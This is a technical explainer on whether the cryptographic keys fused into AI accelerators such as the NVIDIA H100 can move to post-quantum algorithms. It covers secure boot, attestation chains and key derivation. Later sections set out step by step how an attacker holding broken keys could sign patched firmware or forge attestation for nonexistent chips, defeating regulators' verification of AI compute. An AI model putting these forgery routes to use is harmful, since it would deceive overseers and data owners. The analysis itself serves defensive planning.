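# Crypto-agility of keys fused into already deployed AI chips

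## Signatures, secure boot and attestation in brief

Data centres train and run AI models on AI accelerators, which are mostly graphics processors (GPUs) and similar chips. Cryptographic keys protect these chips in two ways. The manufacturer signs the firmware, the low-level software that starts and manages the chip, and the chip checks that signature before running the firmware. A key inside the chip also lets it prove to a remote party that it is genuine and running known firmware. Chips now in service use RSA and elliptic-curve keys for these purposes, and a large enough quantum computer would break both. Unlike ordinary software, some of a chip's cryptography cannot move to newer algorithms, because the manufacturer wrote it permanently into the silicon.

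### Digital signatures

A digital signature shows that the holder of a particular key approved a piece of data and that nobody has altered the data since. The signer creates signatures with a secret private key, and anyone can check them with the matching public key, which cannot create them. To sign a file, the signer runs it through a hash function, which condenses data of any length into a short value called a digest, and then signs the digest. Changing one bit of the file gives an unrelated digest.

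An example with small numbers shows how an RSA signature works. A manufacturer picks two primes, 3 and 11, and multiplies them to get 33. Its public key is 33 together with the exponent 3, and its private key is the exponent 7. Suppose a firmware file has the digest 5. To sign it, the manufacturer computes 5⁷ = 78,125, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 14, as the signature. A chip that receives the file computes the digest itself, then cubes the signature to get 14³ = 2,744 and divides by 33, which leaves a remainder of 5. This matches the digest, so the chip accepts the file. If someone had swapped in a file with the digest 6, the check would have failed. Real RSA works on the same principle but uses numbers of 2,048 or 3,072 bits in place of 33 and pads the digest first.

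Anyone who can factor 33 can compute the private exponent from the public key. An attacker who knows the factors 3 and 11 computes (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20, then finds the private exponent, 7, because 7 times the public exponent, 3, leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 20. RSA is therefore safe only while factoring is hard.

Elliptic-curve signatures, most commonly ECDSA, rely on a different problem. The private key is a large number *k*. The public key is a point *Q* on a curve, computed by adding together *k* copies of a fixed point *G*. Computing *Q* from *k* is quick, but recovering *k* from *Q* should be infeasible. P-256 and P-384 are two standard curves, named for the length in bits of the numbers they use.

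### What Shor's algorithm breaks

In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a quantum algorithm that solves both problems, because both hide a repeating pattern and a quantum computer is very good at finding the length of a repeat. For example, dividing successive powers of 5 by 33 leaves the remainders 5, 25, 26, 31, 23, 16, 14, 4, 20, 1, and then 5 again, so the pattern repeats every ten steps. The fifth remainder, halfway through, is 23. Its neighbours 22 and 24 share the factors 11 and 3 with the modulus, 33, which is therefore 11 times 3. Only finding the length of the repeat needs a quantum computer, because with a 3,072-bit modulus the repeat is far too long for an ordinary computer to find.

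For elliptic curves, the repeating pattern is in sums of the form *aG* + *bQ*, where *Q* is *k* copies of *G* and *k* is the private key. Raising *b* by one and lowering *a* by *k* leaves the sum unchanged, so finding the pattern reveals *k*. A quantum computer that can find such patterns therefore threatens both RSA and elliptic curves, and switching between them gives no lasting protection. Banerjee, Reddy and colleagues, in *Post-Quantum Cryptography for Engineers*, expect such a machine to make today's public-key algorithms obsolete as a class. Q-day is the date when someone can first use a quantum computer to break the RSA or elliptic-curve keys in question.

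Hash functions and random secrets lack the kind of pattern that Shor's algorithm exploits. The best general quantum attack on them is Grover's algorithm, a faster form of trial and error that needs roughly the square root of the usual number of guesses. The Trusted Computing Group's *What is post quantum cryptography, and how is TCG implementing it?* (2025), an explainer from the industry body that writes standards for security chips, mentions the two algorithms together as tools to crack current encryption, but Grover's is far weaker. Against a random 256-bit secret, it still needs about 2¹²⁸ steps, which is out of reach. Many chips hold a device secret, a random value from which a one-way function derives the chip's keys. Shor's algorithm can recover a derived elliptic-curve private key from its public key, but it cannot reverse the one-way function to recover the device secret.

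Ordinary computers, not just quantum ones, may threaten elliptic curves. On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. Anthropic (2026), in a joint statement with OpenAI, said the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics but did not name the algorithms. The NSA gave operators a list of algorithms to look for. From that list, Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers that 256-bit curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought", and that the attack runs on ordinary computers. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because older NSA guidance already specified P-384 and RSA-3072, so the new advisory would favour them with or without an attack.

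Chrome's later decisions favour Valsorda's reading. Chrome will stop trusting certificate authorities that use P-256 keys on 15 March 2027, according to Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026). Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, notes that Chrome will still trust authorities with RSA-2048 keys, although standard estimates rate P-256 as stronger. That choice is strange unless P-256 has become weaker relative to RSA-2048. Nobody has published what it would take to break a P-256 key, so a chip that depends on that curve may have less time than Q-day estimates suggest.

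### Post-quantum signatures and their sizes

Post-quantum signature schemes are designed to be secure against quantum computers, and cryptographers believe they will be. The security of ML-DSA, which the US standards institute NIST published in 2024, relies on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The security of SLH-DSA, LMS and XMSS relies only on hash functions. All four produce larger signatures than the schemes they replace.

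| Scheme | Public key (bytes) | Signature (bytes) | Falls to Shor's algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECDSA P-384 | 96 | 96 | Yes |
| RSA-3072 | 384 | 384 | Yes |
| ML-DSA-87 | 2,592 | 4,627 | No |
| SLH-DSA-128s | 32 | 7,856 | No |
| LMS (192-bit hash, tree of height 15) | 48 | 1,620 | No |

The SLH-DSA and LMS figures come from *Adapting Constrained Devices for Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Reddy, 2026). The others follow from the standard for each scheme and leave out a few bytes of formatting. The schemes are not all equally strong, as ML-DSA-87 belongs to NIST's highest security category and SLH-DSA-128s to its lowest.

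A chip can permanently store a hash of a long public key and read the full key from rewritable memory. The hash is 32 or 48 bytes whatever the algorithm. Working memory is a harder limit than key length. By Reddy's count, a straightforward program for signing with ML-DSA-87 needs at least 79 kilobytes, though slower programs need much less. Checking a signature takes less memory than making one.

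Each LMS signature uses up a one-time key, and using a key twice lets an attacker forge signatures. A tree of height 15 holds 32,768 of these keys. A manufacturer that signs a few firmware releases a year can easily keep track of which keys it has used, but this would be much harder for a chip that answers requests all day. LMS therefore suits firmware better than it suits a chip's own identity.

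Cryptographers trust hash-based schemes somewhat more than lattices, and they gained a reason to in late 2026, when Anthropic published a new quantum attack on the kind of lattice ML-DSA uses. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that the attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations even against the smallest version of ML-DSA, so it is not currently practical. But the group expects the attack to improve and advises adopters to pick the highest security level they can support.

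### Boot ROM, fuses and flash

Whether a chip can change algorithms depends on where its code and keys are stored. The boot ROM, the first code the chip runs, is built into the silicon, so it is identical in every chip of the same design and no update can alter it. A fuse is a one-time-programmable bit, which the manufacturer can set after fabrication and nobody can reset. The manufacturer sets fuses separately on each chip, so they can hold a different device secret in each one. Fuses also store hashes of the manufacturer's public keys, and counters that stop a chip from accepting old firmware with known flaws. The rest of the firmware is in rewritable flash memory, which often sits beside the processor on the circuit board, where anyone holding the board can change it.

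Secure boot makes it safe to run code from memory that anyone might have changed. When the chip powers on, the boot ROM loads the first mutable (replaceable) firmware and the manufacturer's public key. It hashes the key and compares the result with the value in the fuses. If they match, it uses the key to check the firmware's signature, checks the version counter, and only then hands over control. Each stage then checks the next in the same way, and a failed check stops the process. The boot ROM and the fuses are called the root of trust because nothing checks them, so everyone has to assume they behave correctly.

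Secure boot happens inside the chip, where nobody outside can see the outcome. Attestation is a way to report it. As the chip starts, it records hashes, called measurements, of each piece of firmware and of the important settings. Later, an outside party checking the chip, called the verifier, sends it a random number. The chip puts this number and its measurements into a report and signs it with its attestation key. The verifier checks the signature, confirms that the report contains the number it just sent, which rules out a reused old report, and compares the measurements with a list of known good values.

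The verifier must also know that the attestation key belongs to a real chip, which a certificate chain establishes. Web browsers rely on the same kind of chain, in which a root key signs an intermediate key's certificate and the intermediate key signs the website's certificate (Hurst, 2026, *Why your CA is about to have a busy December*). In an accelerator, the manufacturer's root key certifies the device identity key, usually through intermediates. The device identity key is the long-term private key that marks one chip as genuine, and it certifies the attestation key. Anyone who recovers a private key in the chain can forge everything below it.

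Secure boot controls which software a chip runs, and attestation lets an outsider verify what is running. In secure boot, the manufacturer signs the software and the chip checks the signature, using code that may be in unchangeable ROM. For attestation, the chip produces the signature and an outside verifier checks it. The verifier can quickly update its own software to support a new signature scheme, but the chip must also be able to sign with that scheme.

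### Crypto-agility

Crypto-agility is the ability to replace a cryptographic algorithm in a working system without replacing the system. The Cryptography Incident Review Group recommends it for every new design because the replacement algorithms might fail too. The web is already fairly agile. Hurst found that about one in four unexpired web certificates was issued under an authority with a P-256 key, and that nearly all of these certificates will expire before Chrome's deadline. Authorities with other keys will issue the replacements, and most site owners won't notice the change.

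Hardware is less flexible. Many computers hold keys in small security chips called Trusted Platform Modules (TPMs). According to Garrett, most TPMs more than a couple of years old support only RSA-2048 and P-256. Their owners can switch from P-256 to RSA-2048 and accept slower signing, but Shor's algorithm breaks both.

### The outsider and the owner

Two kinds of attacker might want to forge these signatures. The first is an outsider who attacks the chip's owner, such as a criminal group or a foreign intelligence service. It may want to plant its own firmware in a data centre, or to pass off a machine it controls as a genuine accelerator so that customers send it confidential data. The owner will help defend against an outsider. Locked doors, network monitoring and limits on who may install firmware still work after the signatures have failed, and a forged file does no harm until somebody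 gets it onto the chip.

The other adversary is the owner. A regulator or treaty partner may rely on attestation to learn which accelerators an operator has and what firmware they run. An owner who wants to deceive that verifier has the chip in hand and can spend months rewriting the flash, testing the board in a laboratory, and controlling every cable between the chip and the verifier. The facility's physical security now protects the attacker, so the verifier can rely only on the cryptography and the chip's physical resistance to tampering.

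An owner also does not need to wait for a quantum computer if opening the chip is cheaper. Garrett guesses that extracting a private key from a TPM costs a few tens of thousands of dollars at most, and concludes that a weak key in hardware may still be safer than a strong one on a disk if breaking the weak key mathematically costs more than extracting it. The figure is rough and for a different kind of chip, but the same comparison applies to AI chips. Physical extraction yields only one chip's key, and the owner must pay again for the next, but recovering one of the manufacturer's certificate keys mathematically would let the owner pass off any number of invented chips as genuine.

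### Why forgery has to wait for Q-day

An eavesdropper can record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it once a quantum computer exists. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the NSA warns adversaries are already collecting such traffic. Signatures do not carry this risk because authentication, in Reddy's words, "cannot be broken retroactively". A verifier that checks an attestation report in 2027 accepts or rejects it immediately, against a random number it has just chosen, so recovering the private key in 2035 cannot change that decision.

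A US executive order of June 2026 requires the most important systems to adopt post-quantum key exchange first, by 2030, and post-quantum signatures by 2031. Valsorda now thinks signatures can no longer be left for later, because an attack on 256-bit curves with ordinary computers could come before Q-day.

The delay protects decisions already made, but it does less to protect old records and old chips. After Q-day, anyone could sign a report and date it 2027. A regulator could still rely on copies it kept from the time, but not on old logs it asks the owner to produce. A chip whose boot ROM supports only RSA or elliptic-curve signatures will keep accepting signatures under the same key for as long as it runs, including any that an attacker forges after Q-day.

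## What is permanent in an AI chip already in service

Only some of an accelerator's keys and signature checks can change after it leaves the factory. The best-documented example is NVIDIA's H100, a data-centre GPU from the Hopper generation. GPUs from the next generation, Blackwell, start up in much the same way.

NVIDIA has published design overviews and the source code of its Linux driver, but no full specification. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026), by a team from IBM Research and Ohio State University, is the most detailed outside account. The team ran an H100 in an AMD server, modified the driver to log its exchanges with the GPU, and captured the certificates and attestation reports that the GPU returned. They then compared these with NVIDIA's patents and talks. The GPU's firmware is closed, so parts of their account are inference.

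### From power-on to running firmware

A few small processors inside the GPU handle startup and security, separately from the thousands of cores that do the arithmetic. The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) starts first. The GPU System Processor (GSP) manages the chip while it runs, and SEC2 handles encrypted data and commands.

On some boards, a chip outside the GPU starts even earlier: Microchip's CEC1736 controller, which NVIDIA calls an external root of trust. In a developer forum thread about how the H100's root of trust relates to SEC2, an NVIDIA engineer explained that the CEC1736 controls the flash memory that holds the firmware and authenticates the FSP's firmware before the FSP runs it. The FSP's own boot ROM then authenticates the same firmware again. An owner with physical access to the board could in principle bypass the controller because it is a separate part, but the boot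 ROM is inside the GPU's silicon.

According to the Linux kernel documentation, in *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, the FSP starts as soon as the GPU has power and finishes its own secure boot before the driver loads. Gu and colleagues reconstruct the rest of the sequence:

1. The driver unpacks two pieces of GSP firmware, a loader and a resource manager, and copies them into ordinary, unprotected memory on the host computer.
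2. It sends the FSP a message with the loader's address, a hash, a public key and a signature.
3. The FSP copies the loader, checks its signature and starts it.
4. The loader sets aside memory on the GPU, copies the resource manager into it, checks that as well, and starts it.

NVIDIA typically ships both pieces with the driver, so a driver update replaces them. NVIDIA calls the loader "First Mutable Code", but it is first only on the GSP. The first mutable firmware in the whole chip is the FSP's, which the boot ROM checks directly.

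On the older A100, from the Ampere generation, the chain instead begins in SEC2's boot ROM, and the driver has to coordinate more stages. In their talk *Hopper Confidential Computing*, Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud (2023), engineers from NVIDIA and Microsoft, rate the A100's attestation as only partial. The full process described below begins with the H100.

### RSA in the firmware check

The H100's identity key is an elliptic-curve key, but the chip also uses RSA. On both Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, the message that the driver sends to the FSP contains a 48-byte SHA-384 hash, a 384-byte RSA-3072 public key and a 384-byte RSA signature, according to the kernel patch *Hopper/Blackwell: add FSP message structures* (Hubbard, 2026).

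An attack that worked only on elliptic curves, such as the one Valsorda suspects, would therefore leave this check intact, but a quantum computer would break it. Post-quantum signatures would not fit in the current message, because an ML-DSA-87 signature is about twelve times too long and even an LMS signature is about four times too long. The message begins with a version number and a size, so NVIDIA could define a longer one, but the code in the FSP would have to support it.

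The public key arrives in the same message as the signature. If the FSP trusted any key it received, an attacker could sign malicious firmware with a new key and send that key with the signature. The FSP must therefore compare the key with a value it already holds, usually a permanent hash in fuses or ROM. The kernel documentation does not specify where this value is stored. If it is in the FSP's own firmware, NVIDIA could update it.

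The most important check happens earlier, when the boot ROM verifies the FSP's firmware. It matters most because no update can change the boot ROM's code. Its algorithm is less certain. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud list "PKC Firmware Authentication" among Hopper's features, where PKC stands for public-key cryptography. NVIDIA designed the chip before NIST published ML-DSA or SLH-DSA, so the check almost certainly uses RSA or elliptic-curve signatures. RSA-3072 is the best guess because the next stage uses it.

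Older NVIDIA chips did not necessarily use public-key signatures to authenticate firmware. According to *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023), an NVIDIA white paper, the V100 used AES, a cipher in which the same secret key creates an authentication code and checks it. Shor's algorithm does not break AES, but a chip that checks such a code must contain the secret key, and an owner who extracts that key can forge the code.

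### From the identity key to a signed report

During manufacturing, NVIDIA gives each H100 its own "ECC-384" key pair and burns the private key into fuses. According to Nertney, NVIDIA keeps the public key and destroys every other copy of the private one.

"ECC-384" gives only the key's size, but the curve is almost certainly P-384. The GPU proves its identity through the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), an industry standard for device authentication, and P-384 is the only 384-bit curve among SPDM's signature options. NVIDIA (2025) also names P-384 and SHA-384 in its SPDM guide for networking devices. The GPU driver offers no alternative. Its source file, NVIDIA's *SPDM Object Module*, hardcodes what a comment in the code describes as "the only supported configuration".

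At each full reset, the GPU derives an attestation key from a fused secret and measurements of its firmware. The same secret and firmware always give the same key. The identity key then signs a certificate for the attestation key's public half, rather than signing reports directly.

To get proof from the GPU, a verifier first collects a chain of five certificates. NVIDIA's root certificate is at the top. Below it are a certificate for the GPU model, one for the provisioner that certifies individual chips, the device identity certificate, and the attestation certificate. The GPU supplies the last two and the driver the other three. A compromised driver could supply a false root, so the verifier substitutes its own copy of NVIDIA's root certificate. It then checks the signatures up the chain and queries an NVIDIA server, using the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), to see whether the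 company has revoked any of them.

If the chain is valid, the verifier requests the report and checks its signature with the public key in the attestation certificate. The report has 64 measurement records, each with a hash of some firmware or configuration. It also lists the versions of the driver and the VBIOS (the firmware in flash memory). The verifier uses these versions to download two reference integrity manifests (RIMs), which are signed lists of expected measurements. NVIDIA's *Introduction* to its RIM service explains that the company generates these values as part of each driver and VBIOS build. The verifier also checks the manifests' own certificate chains. If all the measurements match, the GPU passes.

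This verifier can be a program in the customer's own virtual machine or a service that NVIDIA runs. NVIDIA's service returns its result as a token signed using a certificate that lasts 24 hours. Customers without an internet connection can verify locally, although Nertney warns that their revocation data may be out of date.

The driver does not check the certificate chain. Its checking function is a stub that always returns "true", and according to a comment in the code, the verifier is responsible for the check. The rules for accepting a chain can therefore change without any change to the GPU.

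### Layered key derivation

The attestation key depends on the GPU's firmware so that altered firmware cannot sign reports with the original firmware's key. The Trusted Computing Group has standardised a general method for this, called the Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE).

Suppose that a chip has a device secret *S* in its fuses, and that *F* is a one-way function with two inputs. At power-on, the boot ROM hashes the first mutable firmware to get a measurement *m*₁ and computes

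*s*₁ = *F*(*S*, *m*₁).

It gives *s*₁ to that firmware and blocks access to *S* until the next reset. The first mutable firmware hashes the next program to get *m*₂, computes

*s*₂ = *F*(*s*₁, *m*₂),

hands over *s*₂ and erases *s*₁. Each stage's value serves as the seed for a key pair, and each key signs a certificate for the next one.

If an attacker replaces the second program with malware, *m*₂ changes, so *s*₂ and the key pair change too. The malware cannot compute the original key without *s*₁, which the earlier stage erased before the malware started. It cannot recover *s*₁ from its own *s*₂ because *F* is one-way.

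The certificates of BlueField-3, an NVIDIA network card with its own processors, show these layers in a real product. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes six certificates, L1 to L6:

| Certificate | Where it comes from | What can change it |
|---|---|---|
| L1 to L3 | Firmware image | A firmware update |
| L4 | NVIDIA writes it to write-protected memory during production | Nothing in normal use |
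| L5 | The device creates it at boot, with a hash of the hardware configuration and first mutable firmware | Any change to either |
| L6 | The device creates it at boot, with a hash of the runtime firmware | Any change to that firmware, or to the layer above |

The L6 private key signs the card's measurements. After a legitimate firmware update, the card creates new L5 and L6 certificates at the next boot, without having to go back to the factory. The key that L4 certifies presumably does not depend on replaceable firmware, because otherwise the first update would change the key and L4 would no longer match it.

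NVIDIA documents the same arrangement for ConnectX-8, another network card. The H100 seems to have a shorter version, with a fused identity key and one derived attestation key. NVIDIA's attestation library has one error code for a certificate with no firmware identifier and another for an identifier that does not match. These codes suggest that GPU certificates also carry firmware hashes, as L5 and L6 do.

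### A fused secret and a fused key pair

Fuses can hold a random device secret or the private half of a key pair. Both are long numbers, but they differ in what a quantum computer can do with them.

A device secret has no corresponding public key. The chip can use the secret to derive a key for any algorithm that it has the code and memory to run, including ML-DSA, which generates a key pair from a random 32-byte seed. Breaking an elliptic-curve key derived from the same secret would not expose the ML-DSA key.

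A chip with a fused elliptic-curve private key gives every verifier a certificate containing the matching public key. New firmware could hash the private key to make a seed for a post-quantum ML-DSA key, but after Q-day anyone with the old certificate could recover the private key, repeat the hash and obtain the same ML-DSA key. The new key would not protect against a quantum attack unless the firmware also mixed in a secret that the attacker could not recover.

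The H100 has a fused private key. Gu and colleagues also describe a fused secret used to derive the attestation key, but it is unclear whether this is a separate value, and only NVIDIA can settle the question. If it is separate, the H100 has a secret that Shor's algorithm cannot recover, and new keys could in principle be derived from it. If it is the identity key under another name, an attacker who recovers that key could also derive the chip's attestation keys for any firmware whose measurements are known.

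### Which processor signs the report

Sources give three different accounts of which processor signs an H100's report. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by the same group, found that in NVIDIA's patents SEC2 signs the report and only SEC2 can access the identity key. The same study read the 2023 talk as saying that the FSP signs it. In the forum thread, the NVIDIA engineer said that an "Attestation partition" on the GSP signs the message.

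In their 2026 paper, Gu and colleagues suggest that NVIDIA moved functions between processors as the architecture evolved. They consider the FSP and SEC2 equivalent for security because both are inside the trusted boundary. That is reasonable for a customer deciding whether to trust the chip today, but crypto-agility depends on whether the signing code can be replaced. An update could add a new signature scheme if firmware does the signing, but not if fixed hardware does. The forum answer is the most direct evidence and suggests that firmware does the signing, so the code is probably replaceable.

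The boot order is also unclear. The engineer's sequence runs from the FSP to the GSP to SEC2, but the kernel documentation excludes SEC2 from the Hopper and Blackwell secure boot. Gu and colleagues found driver code suggesting that SEC2, instead of the FSP, can start the GSP from Blackwell onwards.

One of their experiments illustrates how little an outsider can see. They read all 4.2 million positions in the H100's main window of control registers with the chip's confidential mode on. A firewall made 99.78% of them return zero, but 1,042 still returned other values, and NVIDIA has not published what most of the chip's registers do.

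### Sorting the parts by what can change

The parts of the H100's boot and attestation fall into four classes. The last column separates what NVIDIA's documents and code establish from what is only likely.

| Class | Part | Cryptography | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed in ROM or fuses | FSP boot ROM | Checks a public-key signature, probably RSA-3072 | Check documented, algorithm inferred |
| Fixed in ROM or fuses | Reference value for NVIDIA's firmware-signing key | Probably a hash | Inferred |
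| Fixed in ROM or fuses | Device identity key | Elliptic-curve private key, P-384 | Documented, except the curve's name |
| Fixed in ROM or fuses | Secret behind the attestation key | Random value, or the identity key itself | Reported by Gu and colleagues, nature unclear |
| Fixed in ROM or fuses | Settings for debugging and firmware revocation | None | Documented |
| Replaceable firmware | FSP firmware | Involved in checking an RSA-3072 signature | Documented, division of work with ROM unclear |
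| Replaceable firmware | GSP loader and resource manager | Loader checks the resource manager | Documented |
| Replaceable firmware | Code that signs reports | Elliptic-curve signature, P-384 | Inferred from the forum thread |
| Replaceable certificates | Attestation certificate | Signed by the identity key | Documented |
| Replaceable certificates | Device identity, provisioner and model certificates | Signed by NVIDIA's keys, probably elliptic-curve | Documented, algorithm inferred |
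| Verifier's or vendor's side | Trusted copy of the root certificate, chain checks, revocation service, reference manifests | Whatever NVIDIA and the verifier support | Documented |

Firmware can be replaced, but the new version still has to pass the chip's permanent signature check. NVIDIA can generate a new firmware-signing key at any time, but an H100 will accept only signatures that match the reference value already stored on it. If that value and the signature algorithm are both in ROM or fuses, the signing key is in effect fixed for the life of the chip, even though NVIDIA keeps the private half elsewhere.

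The device identity certificate is easier to replace than its key. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud show the certificate in rewritable memory beside the GPU, and Nertney describes an NVIDIA service that lets a verifier fetch it using an identifier built into the chip. NVIDIA could therefore reissue the certificate under a post-quantum root without changing the GPU. But the new certificate would still be for the same P-384 key, and an attacker who recovered that key could still impersonate the chip.

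Vendors also decide who else may certify a chip. BlueField-3 has spare slots for customers' certificate chains, but NVIDIA does not support other parties' certificates on its external roots of trust (NVIDIA, 2026). A specification from the Open Compute Project, with contributors from AMD, Broadcom, Google and NVIDIA, covers devices whose identity keys can receive certificates from an outside owner. A regulator that did not want to depend on NVIDIA's root could use such a mechanism to certify the keys itself, but this would not change the keys.

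The encrypted link between the driver and the GPU is less of a problem. The two sides agree on session keys with a Diffie–Hellman exchange, which Shor's algorithm can break, so traffic recorded today is at risk. But the driver and the GSP's firmware carry out the exchange, and both can be replaced. The engines that then encrypt the data are fixed in hardware, but *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) specifies 256-bit AES, which is safe from Shor's algorithm.

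### The processor beside the GPU

In confidential mode, an H100 depends on the host's main processor, which has its own permanent keys. The customer's software runs in a confidential virtual machine, which the processor isolates from the server's owner. Nertney and Mandakolathur say this requires a processor with AMD's SEV or Intel's TDX, and they recommend the newer SEV-SNP on AMD machines. The GPU's verifier often runs inside that virtual machine, so a customer needs to trust the processor's attestation before relying on the GPU's. Intel's Trust Authority service combines the two attestations by checking the TDX evidence itself, forwarding the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA, and returning a token that includes NVIDIA's verdict.

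An AMD processor with SEV-SNP signs its reports with a P-384 key, which it derives from a chip-unique secret and its firmware version numbers. AMD certifies that key with 4,096-bit RSA keys. Intel's TDX uses P-256 for its attestation key, the key that certifies it, and Intel's root key. Both companies derive the chip-specific keys from fused secrets, which is more flexible than fusing the keys themselves. If Valsorda is right about 256-bit curves, a GPU with a P-384 identity in an Intel server already relies on a weaker key in the Intel processor.

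Large systems have more of these identities. In the GB200 NVL switch systems, NVIDIA stores the attesting components' private keys in an external root of trust, an internal one or a TPM, depending on the component. Each key chains back to an NVIDIA certificate authority, and an operator would have to consider each type separately.

### Other AI accelerators

Much less is public about AMD's Instinct GPUs, Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Huawei's Ascend. None of these vendors appears to have published enough to fill in the same table, which covers the boot ROM's signature algorithm, the contents of the fuses and the process that signs reports. Amazon runs its accelerators in its own data centres, and Google mostly does the same. Customers there usually see evidence about the host machine or the cloud service rather than a report from the accelerator.

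A chip's design date allows a rough guess at which signature scheme its boot ROM uses. NIST published its main post-quantum signature standards in August 2024, and a boot ROM is final well before the chip goes on sale. Hash-based schemes such as LMS were available earlier, so a vendor could have adopted one to sign its firmware. Without evidence that it did, a verifier should assume that any accelerator sold before 2025 with public-key secure boot uses RSA or elliptic-curve signatures in its boot ROM.

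## Forged firmware and forged identity compared

An attacker with a quantum computer could target several of the private keys behind an accelerator such as the H100. NVIDIA holds the key that signs firmware and the keys that issue certificates, while each chip has its own identity key and attestation key. The attacker computes a private key from the matching public key, away from the chip and without contacting anyone, so nobody can observe the break. The attacker can be detected only after using the key, and how easily depends greatly on which key it is.

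### The firmware signing key

The attacker starts with the public key. For the H100's GSP loader, this is an RSA-3072 key that comes with the driver, which anyone can download. The key that verifies the FSP's own firmware is probably stored with the firmware image in flash. Once a quantum computer has factored the modulus, the attacker can use an ordinary laptop to sign any file.

The attacker then needs firmware to sign. NVIDIA's design is closed, so the practical course is to patch a genuine image, for example to remove a limit or skip a later check. The attacker gives the patched image a version number that passes the chip's counter check, signs it, and writes it to flash or hides it among the driver's files. The chip runs it at the next reset because the signature verifies just as NVIDIA's own would.

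A forged-firmware attack needs real chips, and the attacker must install the firmware on each one, though the same signed file should work on every chip of that design. An owner can take their time installing it, but an outsider must first get past the data centre's other defences.

Attestation is the main way to detect the patched firmware, because its hash matches none that NVIDIA has published. Repair may be impossible. If ROM and fuses fix both the key and the algorithm, NVIDIA cannot make the chip reject forged signatures while still accepting genuine ones. If the forged firmware can set the version fuses, the attacker might also raise the version counter until the chip rejects every genuine release.

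### The certificate-issuing keys

The provisioner, model and root certificates also come with the driver, so these public keys are just as easy to get. The attack has four steps:

1. Recover the private key behind one of those certificates.
2. Generate a new identity key pair on an ordinary computer and sign a certificate for it, with a plausible serial number.
3. Use that identity key to certify a new attestation key.
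4. When a verifier sends its random number, copy the expected measurements from NVIDIA's published manifests into a report and sign it.

Every signature in the chain is valid, even though no GPU is involved. An ordinary computer can do the last three steps in a fraction of a second, so an attacker who breaks one issuing key can forge identities for any number of chips that don't exist.

NVIDIA describes several issuing keys for the security chips in its switch trays: a root key, an intermediate key at headquarters, and multiple provisioning keys for its manufacturing facilities. If these keys all use the same curve, they are equally hard to break, and the root is an attacker's best target. NVIDIA can stop forgeries made with one facility's key by revoking that facility's certificate, but an attacker with the root key can certify new facility keys.

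The attacker does not need to own a quantum computer. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Google Quantum AI, describes "on-setup" attacks on some blockchains, in which one quantum computation produces a backdoor that ordinary computers can then use repeatedly. An issuing key, once recovered by a quantum computer, can be reused in the same way. A P-384 key is a 48-byte number, which a government could pass to an ally or a thief could sell.

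NVIDIA could spot an invented chip because it keeps the public key of every GPU it makes, but an ordinary verifier could not. Asking the revocation server might not help, because the OCSP standard allows a server to answer "good" for any certificate that nobody has revoked, including one that the manufacturer never issued. Forged identity is fairly easy to repair compared with forged firmware. NVIDIA sets up a post-quantum root and reissues certificates for the chips it really made, and verifiers stop trusting the old root, all without any change to the chips.

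On AMD's processors the order of difficulty is reversed, because a quantum computer would take much longer to break AMD's 4,096-bit RSA issuing keys than a chip's own P-384 key. An attacker with an early quantum computer could impersonate real processors, one at a time, before it could forge identities for processors that don't exist.

### The keys inside one chip

A chip shows the public half of its identity key to every verifier, so anyone who has ever verified the chip has the input the attack requires. An attacker who obtains the private half can certify its own attestation keys, report any firmware hash, and answer as that chip from any computer. Meanwhile, the real chip can be switched off, sold abroad or used for something else. A verifier might notice if the same identity appeared in two places at once, but an owner who controls both the chip and the forgery can easily prevent that.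 The verifier can respond by rejecting the identity, but then the genuine chip can't attest either unless it can get another key.

An attacker needs only one such key to steal data. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that a Blackwell GPU releases the keys for the encrypted session only after the attestation chain validates. An attacker who passes that check with a forged chain can pose as the GPU in the session and receive the customer's prompts and model weights.

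Breaking the attestation key takes the same effort as breaking the identity key, because both are on the same curve, but it gives the attacker less. The attestation key depends on the firmware, so a stolen one can forge reports only for that chip running that firmware. A firmware update replaces the key, and the stolen one becomes useless if verifiers then refuse the old version. An attacker would normally break the identity key instead. AMD's processors are an exception, because the key that signs reports is the only chip-specific key in the chain.

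| Key broken | What the attacker needs | Real chip needed? | Chips affected | Who could notice | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware signing key, probably RSA-3072 | Public key, working modified firmware, a way to install it | Yes | Every chip of the design that the attacker can reach | A verifier, if the forged code cannot control its own measurement | Possibly none |
| Issuing key, probably P-384 | Public key from the driver | No | Unlimited invented chips | NVIDIA, or a verifier with a list of real chips | New root and reissued certificates, or a frozen list |
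| One chip's identity key, P-384 | That chip's certificate | No | One | Anyone who sees the identity in two places | Reject the identity, and enrol a new key if the chip can hold one |
| One attestation key, P-384 | That chip's attestation certificate | No | One, on one firmware version | Anyone who sees the identity in two places | Update the firmware and refuse the old version |

### Frozen certificate lists

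A verifier can stop an attacker from using a broken issuing key to pass off invented chips as real, without waiting for a new root. Before Q-day, the verifier obtains a list of every device certificate the manufacturer issued up to a cut-off date. Afterwards, it accepts an older chip only if the chip's certificate is on the list. An invented chip's certificate still has a valid signature, but it is not on the list, so the attacker has to recover the private key of a listed chip.

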